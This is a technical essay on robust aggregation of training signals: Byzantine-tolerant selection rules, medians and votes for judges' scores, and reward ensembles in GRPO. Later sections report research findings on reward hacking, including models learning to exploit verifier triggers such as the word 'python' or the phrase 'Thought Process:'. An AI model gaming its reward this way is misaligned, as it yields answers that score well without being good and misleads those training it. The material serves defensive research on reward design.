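# Robust aggregation of training signals by selecting an existing input

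## When the output must be one of the inputs

Training often combines several reports of one quantity, such as the gradients that different machines compute for the same model, the labels that several annotators give the same picture, or the scores that several judges give the same answer. An aggregation rule turns those reports into the one value that training uses. Averaging computes a new value, while a selection rule, such as majority vote, always returns one of the reports it received. Whoever sets up the training has to choose between computing and selecting before comparing particular rules, because the choice depends on the kind of data reported, and a good error bound doesn't help if the next step of training cannot use the output.

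In a consensus problem in distributed computing, each of n processes proposes a value, and the honest ones must settle on a single value. Up to f of the processes may be Byzantine, meaning that they may report anything, even a value chosen with knowledge of every other report. Agreement alone is too weak a requirement, because the processes could always agree on zero. The problem therefore also needs a validity condition, which *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) treats as a map from the honest proposals to the set of admissible decisions. A training server that collects every report itself does not need to reach agreement, but it must still decide which outputs are admissible, so the same definitions apply.

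### The possible requirements

The simplest requirement is membership, which means that the output must equal one of the n inputs, whoever sent it. *Time-Free and Timer-Based Assumptions Can Be Combined to Solve Authenticated Byzantine Consensus* (2015) points out that a faulty process in a network can propose different values to different recipients, so it has no single "proposed value". This problem does not arise when one server receives one report from each source.

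Honest-input validity is stricter. The output must be a value that some honest source reported. The literature has several names for this condition. *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) calls it Strong Validity, whereas Civit and colleagues call it Correct-Proposal Validity and use "Strong Validity" for a much weaker condition, unanimity, which requires only that if all honest sources report the same value, the output is that value. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two possible values, but not when there are more. Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* with the example of a room's temperature. Honest thermometers differ by small measurement errors, so their reports are never unanimous, and the unanimity condition permits any output, including a temperature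 that only an attacker reported.

Intrusion tolerance requires the output to be either an honest input or an explicit "no answer". *Self-stabilizing Byzantine- and Intrusion-tolerant Consensus* (Duvignau, Raynal and Schiller, 2021) builds on an earlier algorithm in which each process waits for at least n − f values and endorses its own value only if at least n − 2f of them match it. That algorithm assumes f < n/3, so n − 2f exceeds f and at least one honest process must hold the value. A central server can use a simpler test and return a value only if at least f + 1 sources reported it.

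Convex validity allows an output that is not one of the inputs, as long as it lies in the convex hull of the honest inputs. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of those inputs, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For single numbers, it is the range from the lowest honest input to the highest.

A looser condition requires only that each coordinate of the output stay within the range of the honest values for that coordinate. The output must then lie in the smallest axis-parallel box that contains the honest vectors, so *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) calls this condition box validity. A server can meet it without knowing which vectors are honest. In each coordinate, the server discards the f largest and f smallest values, and every remaining value lies between two honest ones.

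Median validity applies to single numbers and requires the output to be near the middle of the honest values, not just within their range. *SENATE* (Jiang, Krishnamachari and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition from earlier work, in which an output is valid if it lies within f places of the median when the honest values are sorted. With nine sources, two of them Byzantine (f = 2), the median of the seven honest values is the fourth, so the output may lie anywhere from the second to the sixth.

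Honest-input validity implies convex validity, which implies box validity. Membership implies none of these, because the rule may return a hostile input.

### How values get fabricated unnoticed

A fabricated value is an output that no source reported. It takes no attacker to produce one, and often no error message follows.

The median of an even number of scores may not be one of those scores. If four judges rate an answer 2, 3, 7 and 8, the usual library function for the median returns 5, the midpoint of the two middle scores. No judge gave the answer a 5, and they were evenly split between thinking it poor and thinking it good. If the scores are verdicts coded 0 and 1, the same function can return 0.5, which is neither verdict. Deciding in advance to use the lower of the two middle scores would ensure that the output is one of the inputs.

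The coordinate-wise median can fail less obviously on one-hot labels, which have a 1 for the chosen class and 0s elsewhere. When three annotators choose three different classes, their labels are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Each coordinate has one 1 and two 0s, so the median of each is 0 and the result is (0,0,0), which does not represent any class. This result satisfies box validity because every coordinate is within the reported range, but it lies outside the convex hull of the inputs, where the entries of every point sum to 1. If the program then looks for the largest entry, it finds a three-way tie and, in many libraries, returns the first class in the list.

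The same problem occurs with probabilities. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (2013) describes processes that start from probability vectors, agree on each coordinate separately and may end with (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each entry is acceptable on its own, but the entries sum to 1/2, so the vector is not a probability distribution.

Averaging and then rounding is worse, because the result looks like a normal label. Suppose that 1 stands for "spam", 2 for "personal" and 3 for "invoice", and four annotators answer 1, 1, 3 and 3. The average is 2, so the message is labeled "personal", which no annotator chose. Convex validity doesn't prevent this error, because 2 lies within the range of the honest inputs and the numbers are only names for categories. Constantinescu and colleagues make the same point about candidates in an election, and for voting they point to conditions from social choice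 theory instead.

### Which rules meet which requirements

The table assumes at least one Byzantine source and an honest majority, n > 2f. In the table, d is the number of coordinates, and a dash marks a condition that does not fit the kind of input. The medoid is the input with the smallest total distance to all the others. The geometric median minimises the same total over all points in space, not only the inputs. Krum returns the input whose nearest neighbours lie closest to it, and Multi-Krum averages the several inputs with the best such scores. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) defines the last three rules in the table. Minimum-diameter averaging takes the mean of the n − f inputs that lie most tightly together. The safe-area rule picks a point in the convex hull of every group of n − f inputs. The hyperbox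 rule picks a point inside the trimmed box described above.

| Rule | Some input | An honest input | Honest convex hull | Honest range in each coordinate | Median validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | no | no | no | no | no |
| Median, odd number of scores | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Median, even number, midpoint | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Plurality vote over m labels | yes | only if n > m·f | – | – | – |
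| Vote with f + 1 threshold | yes, or no answer | yes, or no answer | – | – | – |
| Coordinate-wise median | no | no | no | yes | – |
| Geometric median | no | no | no | no | – |
| Medoid | yes | no | no | no | – |
| Krum | yes | no | no | no | – |
| Multi-Krum, two or more inputs | no | no | no | no | – |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | no | no | no | no | – |
| Safe area | no | no | if f < n/max(3, d+1) | if f < n/max(3, d+1) | – |
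| Hyperbox | no | no | no | yes | – |

The threshold vote is the one row that achieves intrusion tolerance whatever the number of labels.

One example accounts for most of the "no" entries among the vector rules. Four honest sources report (1,0,0), (−1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,−1,0), and a hostile source reports (0,0,0.1). The hostile vector is about 1.005 from each honest vector, while the honest vectors are at least 1.41 from one another. The hostile vector therefore has the smallest total distance and the best Krum score. It is also the geometric median, so all three rules return it, even though it lies outside the honest hull and its third coordinate is outside the honest range, where every value is 0. Multi-Krum averages it with honest vectors and keeps part of the displacement. The coordinate-wise median returns (0,0,0), which is inside the hull, but the one-hot labels show that this rule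 can also return a point outside it.

Selection is safer when each input is a single number. For an odd number of inputs, the medoid, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median all reduce to the ordinary median. More than half the inputs lie at or below the median and more than half lie at or above it, so with an honest majority, at least one honest score lies on each side. The median may still be an attacker's score, but only if that score falls between two honest ones.

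### What membership guarantees

If all the inputs to a selection rule share a property, the output has it too. If every input is a one-hot vector, a ranking without repeats or a program that compiles, so is the output. A Byzantine source may send something malformed, so the server has to test each input before applying the rule. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (2022) includes such a test in the problem definition. A predicate defines which inputs are "valid", for instance only points whose entries are non-negative and sum to one, and the output must lie in the convex hull of the valid inputs. This is enough for probability vectors, because an average of probability vectors is also a probability vector. But one-hot vectors, rankings and programs generally can't be averaged to give another of the same kind, so testing them guarantees a valid output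 only if the rule then selects one that passed.

When the output must be one of the inputs, it can also be traced to the machine, annotator or judge that supplied it, or to more than one if they sent the same value. An average of fifty gradients, by contrast, depends on all fifty. An engineer who finds a bad label in the training set can look up who supplied it and what else that source supplied.

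When the inputs are vectors, selecting one of them guarantees that the output's norm, or length, cannot exceed the largest input norm. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, assume a similar bound, in which the output norm is at most a constant F times the largest input norm. They need it because their server contacts only a sample of machines in each round, and in an unlucky round every machine in the sample may be Byzantine. No rule can then find an honest direction, but the server can still limit how far the round moves the model by shortening every over-long message to a fixed length before applying the rule. They also show that passing their test of robustness does not guarantee this bound, because adding Gaussian noise of suitable variance to a robust rule gives another rule that passes the test, with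 a constant twice as large, but whose output norm has no upper limit.

Every selection rule satisfies the norm bound with F = 1, and so does the average. The coordinate-wise median can violate it. For example, given (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), each of length about 1.41, the median is (1,1,1), of length about 1.73. For an odd number n of inputs, the median satisfies the bound with an F below √2, because in each coordinate at least (n + 1)/2 of the inputs are at least as large in magnitude as the median, and the limit follows from adding up the squares. All these bounds scale with the largest input, so unless inputs are shortened first, one attacker who sends a vector of length a million raises the bound to at least a million.

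Requiring the output to be one of the inputs does not stop a rule from returning the attacker's own report, which can be traceable, well-formed and modest-looking but still hostile. It is easiest to work out how often a rule can prevent this when the inputs are votes.

### How many attackers a vote can bear

Suppose n annotators choose among m labels, and f of them are attackers who all vote for a label that no honest annotator chose. The n − f honest votes fall on the other m − 1 labels. Attackers do best when those votes spread evenly, which leaves (n − f)/(m − 1) on each label. The hostile label wins if f is larger than that, and multiplying out gives

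f(m − 1) > n − f, that is, n < m·f.

With nine annotators, three attackers and four labels, the six honest votes can split 2, 2 and 2, so the three hostile votes make the fourth label win. With ten annotators, the seven honest votes can split no more evenly than 3, 2 and 2 across three labels, so the attackers' label can only tie. Ties remain possible up to n = 12, which equals m·f. At thirteen, ten honest votes fall on three labels, so at least one label receives four or more, and three attackers cannot match it.

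Neiger (1993), in *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, showed that in consensus with honest-input validity, known as strong consensus, the number of processors that must stay correct depends on how many values are possible. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity*, give his bound as a formula: with n processors, m possible values and at most f faulty processors, no rule can solve the problem when n ≤ m·f. The same bound holds for a single server collecting labels from n sources. If n ≤ m·f, the sources can be divided into m groups of at most f each, with every group reporting a different label. Any one of these groups could be exactly the attackers, so whatever label the rule returns, it is possible that no honest source chose it. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) generalizes this reasoning into the containment condition, under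 which a rule needs an output that is admissible for every set of sources that could be the honest ones.

Plurality vote reaches the limit exactly. When n > m·f, the winner has at least n/m votes, which is more than f, so at least one of those votes is honest. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* proves that networks in which processes communicate only with each other and cannot sign messages also need n > 3f for any non-trivial validity condition. This extra requirement does not apply to a server that receives input directly from every source.

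The limit is severe for large label sets. With a thousand classes, even a single attacker requires more than a thousand annotators per item. But this is the worst case, where honest annotators disagree as much as possible, and on most real items they don't. A server can also check each item after the vote, because any winner with more than f votes has at least one honest vote, for any n and m. In the nine-annotator example, the winner had only three votes, so a threshold of four would have produced "no answer". The server would then have had to drop the item or have it annotated again, but it would not have accepted a false label.

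An output that matches an honest node's input may still not be the value with the most honest votes. Xu and colleagues describe ten nodes, of which seven are honest and vote 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. If the three Byzantine nodes also vote for 1, it beats 0 by five votes to three. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee the honest favourite when its lead over the runner-up is at most f, the number of Byzantine nodes. *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003) introduced a measure of this shortfall, the number of honest votes by which any other value may exceed the chosen one. For a plurality vote that number is never more than f, since f Byzantine nodes can add at most f votes to a trailing value.

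### When to insist on selection

The case for selecting an existing input is strongest where no meaningful average exists, as with categories, rankings, written answers and code. For the structured outputs among these, the medoid can replace the vote if there is a sensible way to measure distance. Selection can also make auditing easier, even when the inputs are numbers. A laboratory that must be able to show where each training label came from will prefer a score that a named judge gave to one that no judge gave.

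Requiring the output to be one of the inputs suits gradients poorly. A machine's gradient, computed on a random sample of data, equals the true gradient only in expectation, and averaging honest gradients cancels part of the noise. Robust rules are therefore usually judged by the squared distance between their output and the honest average, which is how Malinovsky and colleagues define robustness. Returning one of the inputs does not in itself improve a rule's score on this measure. In the five-vector example above, the honest average is (0,0,0). The hostile vector lies 0.1 from it and every honest vector lies 1 from it, so a rule guaranteed to return an honest input would land ten times as far from the average as one that returned the attacker's. Selecting a single input also loses accuracy when nobody is attacking.

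No rule can guarantee that the input it selects came from an honest machine. Real-valued vectors rarely coincide, so all n reports may differ, and any one of them may be the attacker's. Constantinescu and colleagues cite the corresponding impossibility for large input spaces. A rule that requires f + 1 matching reports would return no answer almost every time. Convex validity is possible in principle, but Cambus and colleagues call the safe-area method "only of theoretical interest" for their setting, because it needs f < n/(d + 1) once d exceeds 2. A model with a million parameters would need more than a million machines to withstand one attacker.

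Researchers have therefore relaxed the geometric requirement. Box validity needs no more sources as d grows, but the box has corners far from every honest vector, as (0,0,0) was for the one-hot labels. That distance can grow with the square root of d. *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (2026) proposes keeping the output close to the smallest ball that encloses the honest inputs, aiming for a guarantee that does not weaken as d grows. None of these relaxations requires the output to be an existing input, and there seems to be little reason to require it for gradients. A designer who picks Krum or the medoid for gradients needs a reason other than membership, such as resistance to outliers, and has to justify the choice by the output's distance to the honest average.

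Single scores are the easiest case. With an odd number of judges, the median is always one of the scores they gave. If most of the judges are honest, it also lies within the range of the honest scores and near their middle, so requiring the output to be an existing input rules out very few desirable results.

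## Combining scores and rewards with the median

When every report is a single number, the median is the obvious selection rule, but it makes sense only if the numbers share a scale. If one judge marks answers out of 5, another out of 10 and a third out of 100, the median of the raw marks will almost always be the mark out of 10, whatever the other two judges think of the answer.

### Preparing the scores

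*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) puts judges on a common scale by replacing each score s with r = (s − μ)/τ. In the simplest case, μ is the judge's average score and τ is the spread of its scores. For example, if three judges give an answer 4, 6 and 75, their averages are 3.5, 6 and 70, and their spreads are 0.5, 2 and 10, then the rescaled scores are 1, 0 and 0.5. The median is 0.5, so the third judge's score of 75 is selected. The median of the raw scores is the second judge's 6, which is the least favorable of the three after rescaling.

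Afrin and Shihab estimate μ and τ on answers held out from training and final evaluation. When equal steps in a judge's scores don't correspond to equal steps in quality, they recommend fitting a rising curve, instead of a straight line, to a common target. Neither adjustment removes a judge's leniency on a particular prompt.

With an odd number n of scores, the median is the one in position (n + 1)/2. With an even number, the designer must choose in advance between the lower median, in position n/2, and the upper median, just above it. The lower median is the more cautious choice for a reward, because approving a bad answer tends to do more damage in training than rejecting a good one. With only two judges, the lower median is the minimum, so one unduly harsh judge can decide every score. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation by language models, uses the median of three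 judges, but switches to the mean when a judge is excluded for sharing a vendor with the model under test.

A weighted median can give more influence to more reliable sources. Each source gets a positive weight, and the rule adds up the weights from the lowest score upward and returns the first score at which the running total reaches half the total weight. Given scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 with weights 1, 1 and 3, the running total is 1, then 2, then 5, so the rule returns 0.9, where the running total first passes 2.5. If one source has more than half the total weight, the result is always that source's score.

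The weights should therefore come from each source's record on answers of known quality, never from its own claims. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) weights language-model judges by 1/(1 + V), where V is the variance of the mark under the probabilities a judge assigns to marks 1 to 5. It uses these weights in an average, where they do limited harm. V cannot exceed 4 on this scale, so the weights run from 0.2 to 1. In a weighted median, one hostile judge reporting complete certainty would outweigh four honest judges who each split their probability evenly between 1 and 5.

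### Why a minority cannot push the median out of the honest range

For an even number of scores, the lower and upper medians also stay within the honest range, by the same counting argument as for the median of an odd number. At least n/2 scores lie at or below each of these medians and at least n/2 lie at or above it, so with f < n/2 Byzantine scores, both groups contain at least one honest score.

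The argument also holds for the weighted median if the Byzantine sources have less than half of the total weight. In the unweighted case, it fails at f = n/2. For example, if two of four scores are hostile and sit at the bottom of the list, they can set the lower median as low as they like. The median's breakdown point, meaning the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can push the output arbitrarily far, is therefore about one half, whereas a single unbounded score can move the mean to any value.

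Judges' scores are usually bounded, though, and on a fixed scale the mean is less fragile than its breakdown point suggests. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, four honest judges give 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a fifth judge is hostile. The fifth judge can make the median any number from 0 to 1, because every such number lies between two honest scores, but can only move the mean between 0.4 and 0.6. The containment guarantee is less useful the more the honest judges disagree.

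### The price in extra raters

Now suppose there are no attackers and each rater reports the true value plus independent, symmetric noise. (Under skewed noise, the mean and the median estimate different quantities.) The mean of n reports has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single report.

The number of reports below the true value is n/2 on average, with a standard deviation of about √n/2. Near the center there are about n·g reports per unit of score, where g is the density of the noise at its median. A deviation of √n/2 reports therefore shifts the sample median by about (√n/2)/(n·g) = 1/(2g√n), and squaring this gives the median's asymptotic variance, 1/(4ng²).

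Gaussian noise has g = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the variance of the median is (π/2)·σ²/n. This is about 1.57 times the variance of the mean, so the median needs about 157 raters to be as precise as the mean of 100. The ratio is a little lower for small panels, at about 1.35 with three raters and 1.43 with five.

The median is more precise than the mean under Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. Laplace noise with scale b has variance 2b² and density 1/(2b) at its center, so the mean of n scores has variance 2b²/n and the median has variance b²/n. The median of a hundred raters' scores therefore has the same variance as the mean of two hundred. If judges mostly agree but occasionally misread the task completely, their errors are probably closer to Laplace noise than to Gaussian noise.

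### Raters who care about the result

A rater who expects the scores to be averaged has a reason to exaggerate. If two other raters have given 4 and 5, a third who wants the result to be 6 can get it by reporting 9. Under the median, the result is 5 whether the third rater reports 6 or 9, and a report below 5 would only move it further from 6.

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that raters cannot gain by misreporting when the median is used and their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each rater has one favorite result and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. He also showed that every rule with this property takes the median of the reported favorites and some fixed values the designer chose beforehand, provided the rule treats raters alike and uses only their reported favorites as input.

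"Truthful" here means reporting the result the rater wants, which may differ from what the rater believes the answer deserves. A rater who wants a rival's answer to score 0 and reports 0 is truthful in Moulin's sense. The theorem also assumes that the rater cares only about this result, and not about, for example, a bonus for agreeing with the panel.

Details of the procedure can break the property too. If two raters favor 4 and 8 and the rule returns the midpoint, the second rater can raise the result from 6 to 7 by reporting 10, whereas the lower median stays at 4. Raters can also influence the outcome if their current reports help set μ, τ or the weights.

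*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the idea from single scores to reward functions with d parameters. Its method estimates each labeler's parameters separately, takes the coordinate-wise median, and trains cautiously to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/N) as the number N of data points grows. But the paper also proves that, with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total welfare. The worst case behind this bound is contrived, with one option that suits nearly everybody and is hardly anyone's favorite, but it shows that resistance to lying can greatly reduce total welfare.

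### Pass/fail rewards

A verifier that only passes or fails an answer reports 1 or 0, and the median of an odd number of such reports is a majority vote. Take five independent verifiers that each pass a certain answer with probability 0.6. The expected mean of their reports is 0.6. A majority passes the answer if at least three of them do, and the probability of that is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.683.

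The same calculation gives a majority pass probability of 0.317 for an answer that each verifier passes with probability 0.4, 0.942 for 0.8 and 0.991 for 0.9. Majority voting widens the gap between the 0.4 and 0.6 answers from 0.2 to 0.365 and narrows the gap between the 0.8 and 0.9 answers from 0.1 to 0.049.

Whether this matters depends on what the 0.6 represents. If the answer is correct and each verifier is wrong 40% of the time, 0.683 is closer to the truth. But if the answer is partly good and the verifiers disagree because they weigh its merits differently, the vote distorts a graded signal.

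The distortion can leave a model with nothing to learn from. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to one prompt. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. If four answers get 5, 4, 4 and 3 passing votes out of five, the mean ranks them, but a majority vote passes all four. Their rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training.

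*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this kind of loss with single judges. Late in training, an 8-billion-parameter judge gave almost constant rewards within each of eight sampled groups, although it had been accurate on a fixed set of test answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge kept more variation in its rewards and produced the strongest trained model in the comparison. The finding of almost constant rewards comes from a small sample of only eight groups.

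The median can suit evaluation better than training. When three judges give 1, 1 and 0, *DLawBench* prefers the median of 1 because the mean of 2/3 matches no judge's verdict. In training, that 2/3 may be useful because it ranks the answer below one that all three judges passed. *DLawBench* also compared the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two dimensions that call for the most case-specific judgment, using the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

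### Mean, median and minimum in training

No study seems to have directly compared all three rules on current language models. The closest is *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which trained models against ensembles of reward models (models that predict which answers people will prefer) and compared the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus one standard deviation. The minimum did worse overall, although it and the mean minus one standard deviation did slightly better than the plain mean for smaller models on a summarization task. The choice of reward models seems to have mattered more than the rule for combining them. Reward models that differed from pretraining onward made better ensembles than ones that differed only in fine-tuning. None of the ensembles eliminated reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the answers.

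Later experiments have mostly not used the median. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), for example, used ensembles of five reward models as baselines and combined the models' scores using the mean, the worst score or an uncertainty-weighted objective.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO on medical questions, using language-model judges to score its answers against a list of criteria. They tested the results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which the model scored 0.257 before this training.

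| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Mean of the two | 0.307 |
| Mean of the two, dropping strong disagreements | 0.347 |

Averaging a better judge with a worse one gave a result between the two. The improvement came from dropping the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges differed most. Liu and colleagues replaced the reward of each such answer with the average reward of the rest of its group, so that its advantage was zero. This resembles the threshold vote that returns "no answer" when too few sources agree.

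The best configuration scored 0.364, against 0.339 for the best of five single judges. Some of this gain may reflect a shared bias, because GPT-4o-mini graded the benchmark and was also a training judge in one of the pairs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with fixed answers, the best ensemble scored only slightly higher than the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406). With two judges, a rule that selects an existing score can only take the lower or the higher one, and the main comparison includes neither rule.

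*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for the mean. It used four evaluators, the model in training and three frozen models from other developers, and averaged the log probabilities they gave to "Yes" when judging a solution. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

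An average of logarithms already gives a single doubtful evaluator nearly a veto. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth at 0.001, the averaged logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.16. The median would be 0.9, and the fourth evaluator's doubt would not affect it. Switching to the median seems unlikely to have prevented this failure, unless the trained model was fooling only a minority of the evaluators.

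*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical case for averaging reward models. It bounds the loss from training on an imperfect reward by that reward's mean-square distance from the true one, and shows that averaging reduces this distance. But it measures the distance on answers from the model before training. Long training produces answers that the original model rarely gave, which may be why the four evaluators helped at first and then stopped.

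The median has worked better in another part of GRPO. *MC-GRPO* (2026) leaves each answer's reward unchanged but measures advantages from the group median instead of the group mean. It samples one extra answer per group to make the number odd, then discards the median answer, whose advantage is zero. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was higher than with the mean for groups of two and of four. The gain in training reward was smaller for groups of four, as one would expect, because an outlier distorts the mean of a smaller group more.

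### Random errors in the reward

Five verifiers need five times as many grading calls as one, and whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on how much a single imperfect verifier harms training. Suppose the verifier passes wrong answers at a rate a and fails right ones at a rate b, regardless of what else is in the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected reward is then a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a right one. The errors shrink the difference in expected reward from 1 to J = 1 − a − b, but right answers still earn more on average as long as J is positive.

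Under this model, random noise should mainly slow learning, and several experiments support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and, with some probability, inverted the test results for all the answers in a group. When they inverted 20% of groups, the average score on 90 held-out problems stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without corruption. The 95% interval for this difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate loss. At 30% the score was two points below the uncorrupted result, and at 40% performance fell substantially.

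Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, but the average update still points the right way if this happens less than half the time. Errors that affect individual answers scramble the ranking within a group and seem to hurt more. The final score was 0.884 without noise. At a 10% error rate, it was 0.883 with inverted groups, 0.863 with corrupted answers, and 0.852 with corrupted single tests. Most of these settings had only a few training runs.

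*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier error and finds the same tolerance elsewhere, with exceptions. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In another, with J fixed at 0.3, the trained model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures, compared with 20.8 without noise. This difference between false passes and false failures is the reason for preferring the lower median. The evidence comes mostly from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a version of Qwen.

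Combining verifiers helps when their errors are random and independent, and whether the mean or the majority vote works better depends on how accurate the verifiers are. One way to compare the two is to divide the gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers by the standard deviation of the reward. For five verifiers that are each wrong 20% of the time, this ratio is about 3.4 for the mean and 3.8 for the majority vote. If each is wrong 40% of the time, it is 0.91 for the mean and 0.78 for the vote. Majority voting removes much of the noise from good verifiers, but with poor ones it discards information that the mean keeps.

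A designer who knows the error rates can also correct a single verifier's reward. Cai and colleagues replace the reported reward R with (R − a)/(1 − a − b), which equals the true reward on average. With a false-pass rate a = 0.1 and a false-failure rate b = 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a failure −0.14. By design, these are new values rather than rewards the verifier reported. The correction must come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. A second version needs only the false-failure rate, and Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

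*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) tested a similar correction, first with artificial flips and then with real reward models whose error rates it estimated from held-out data. Gupta and Joshi report that uncorrected flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model, and that the correction raised it by up to 6.7 points with real reward models. Evidently, one can't assume that a new setup will tolerate random noise.

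Real judges don't err at random, so Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks using a range of language models as verifiers. Three frontier models graded the results. Gemma 4 26B, a cheap verifier, came within one point of the best verifier tested, on average. It cost $0.45 per thousand medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 at more thorough grading settings. A panel of five such cheap verifiers would still be inexpensive, but it would have little room to improve on a single one.

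A verifier's agreement with the frontier graders only roughly predicted how well it trained other models. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 on the mixed medical set after training with GPT oss 20B and 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the graders. Training with a very weak verifier lowered the smallest model's score well below its score before training.

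### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors depend on something in the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Some are fairly harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on held-out tests. Wrong reference answers do more damage, lowering accuracy by between 1.5 and 9.8 points as their share rose from 10% to 100%.

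The worst cases are false passes that the model can produce at will. In one controlled experiment in the survey, a verifier passed any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. With a language-model judge that approved stock openings, 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it earned too little reward compared with answering correctly.

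A median could be worthwhile against triggers that fool some of the verifiers. With pass/fail scores, the median is a majority vote, so an answer that fools two verifiers out of five gets no reward. The mean gives it 0.4, which is enough to reinforce the trick if the other answers in the group failed. If the trigger fools three verifiers, the vote gives full reward and the mean gives only 0.6. The median therefore protects better than the mean when most of the verifiers are immune, and worse when most are fooled. Judges built from similar models may well share weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi found no tests within reinforcement learning of aggregation rules designed for judges with correlated errors.

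No rule that uses only the judges' scores can correct an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount to the true quality of an answer and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error. The scores do not change, so any such rule, including the median, gives the same result as before.

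## Choosing among labels, rankings and written answers

The median works on scores because scores have an order. Labels such as "cat", "dog" and "horse" have no order, and neither do three translations of one sentence. An aggregation rule can still count exact matches among such reports or measure how far apart they are.

### Votes for categories

With only a few categories, counting exact matches is usually enough to choose a label. Plurality vote returns the label with the most reports, even if that is less than half of them. The designer has to decide in advance how to break ties. Python's standard counter ranks tied labels in the order they first appear, so the result may depend on which annotator answered first. Choosing at random among the tied labels, or asking for one more annotation, avoids this.

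Guaranteeing an honest winner among m labels requires more than m·f annotators. A more common problem is that annotators differ in skill. Suppose three annotators answer a yes/no question independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their majority answer is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the first annotator alone.

Weighted voting fixes this if the accuracies are known. When both answers are equally likely before the vote, each vote for an answer from an annotator with accuracy p multiplies that answer's odds by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote should have a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The three annotators get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first outvotes the other two together. An annotator who guesses at random has p = 0.5 and gets a weight of zero.

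### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Usually nobody knows the annotators' accuracies. In a 1979 study of patients' recorded answers, Dawid and Skene proposed estimating them together with the true labels. Their model describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) defines as the probabilities of each response given each true label. For example, an annotator may often mistake a horse for a donkey but never for a cat.

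The estimation runs in a loop:

1. For each item, start with the share of votes that each label received, and treat these shares as probabilities.
2. Using those probabilities, estimate how common each label is. Then fill in each annotator's matrix by asking how often the annotator answered j on items whose label seems to be k. An item that is 70% likely to be a horse counts as 0.7 of a horse.
3. Recompute the probabilities for each item. For each label k, multiply its overall frequency by the matrix entries for the answers the annotators actually gave, then rescale so that the results sum to one.
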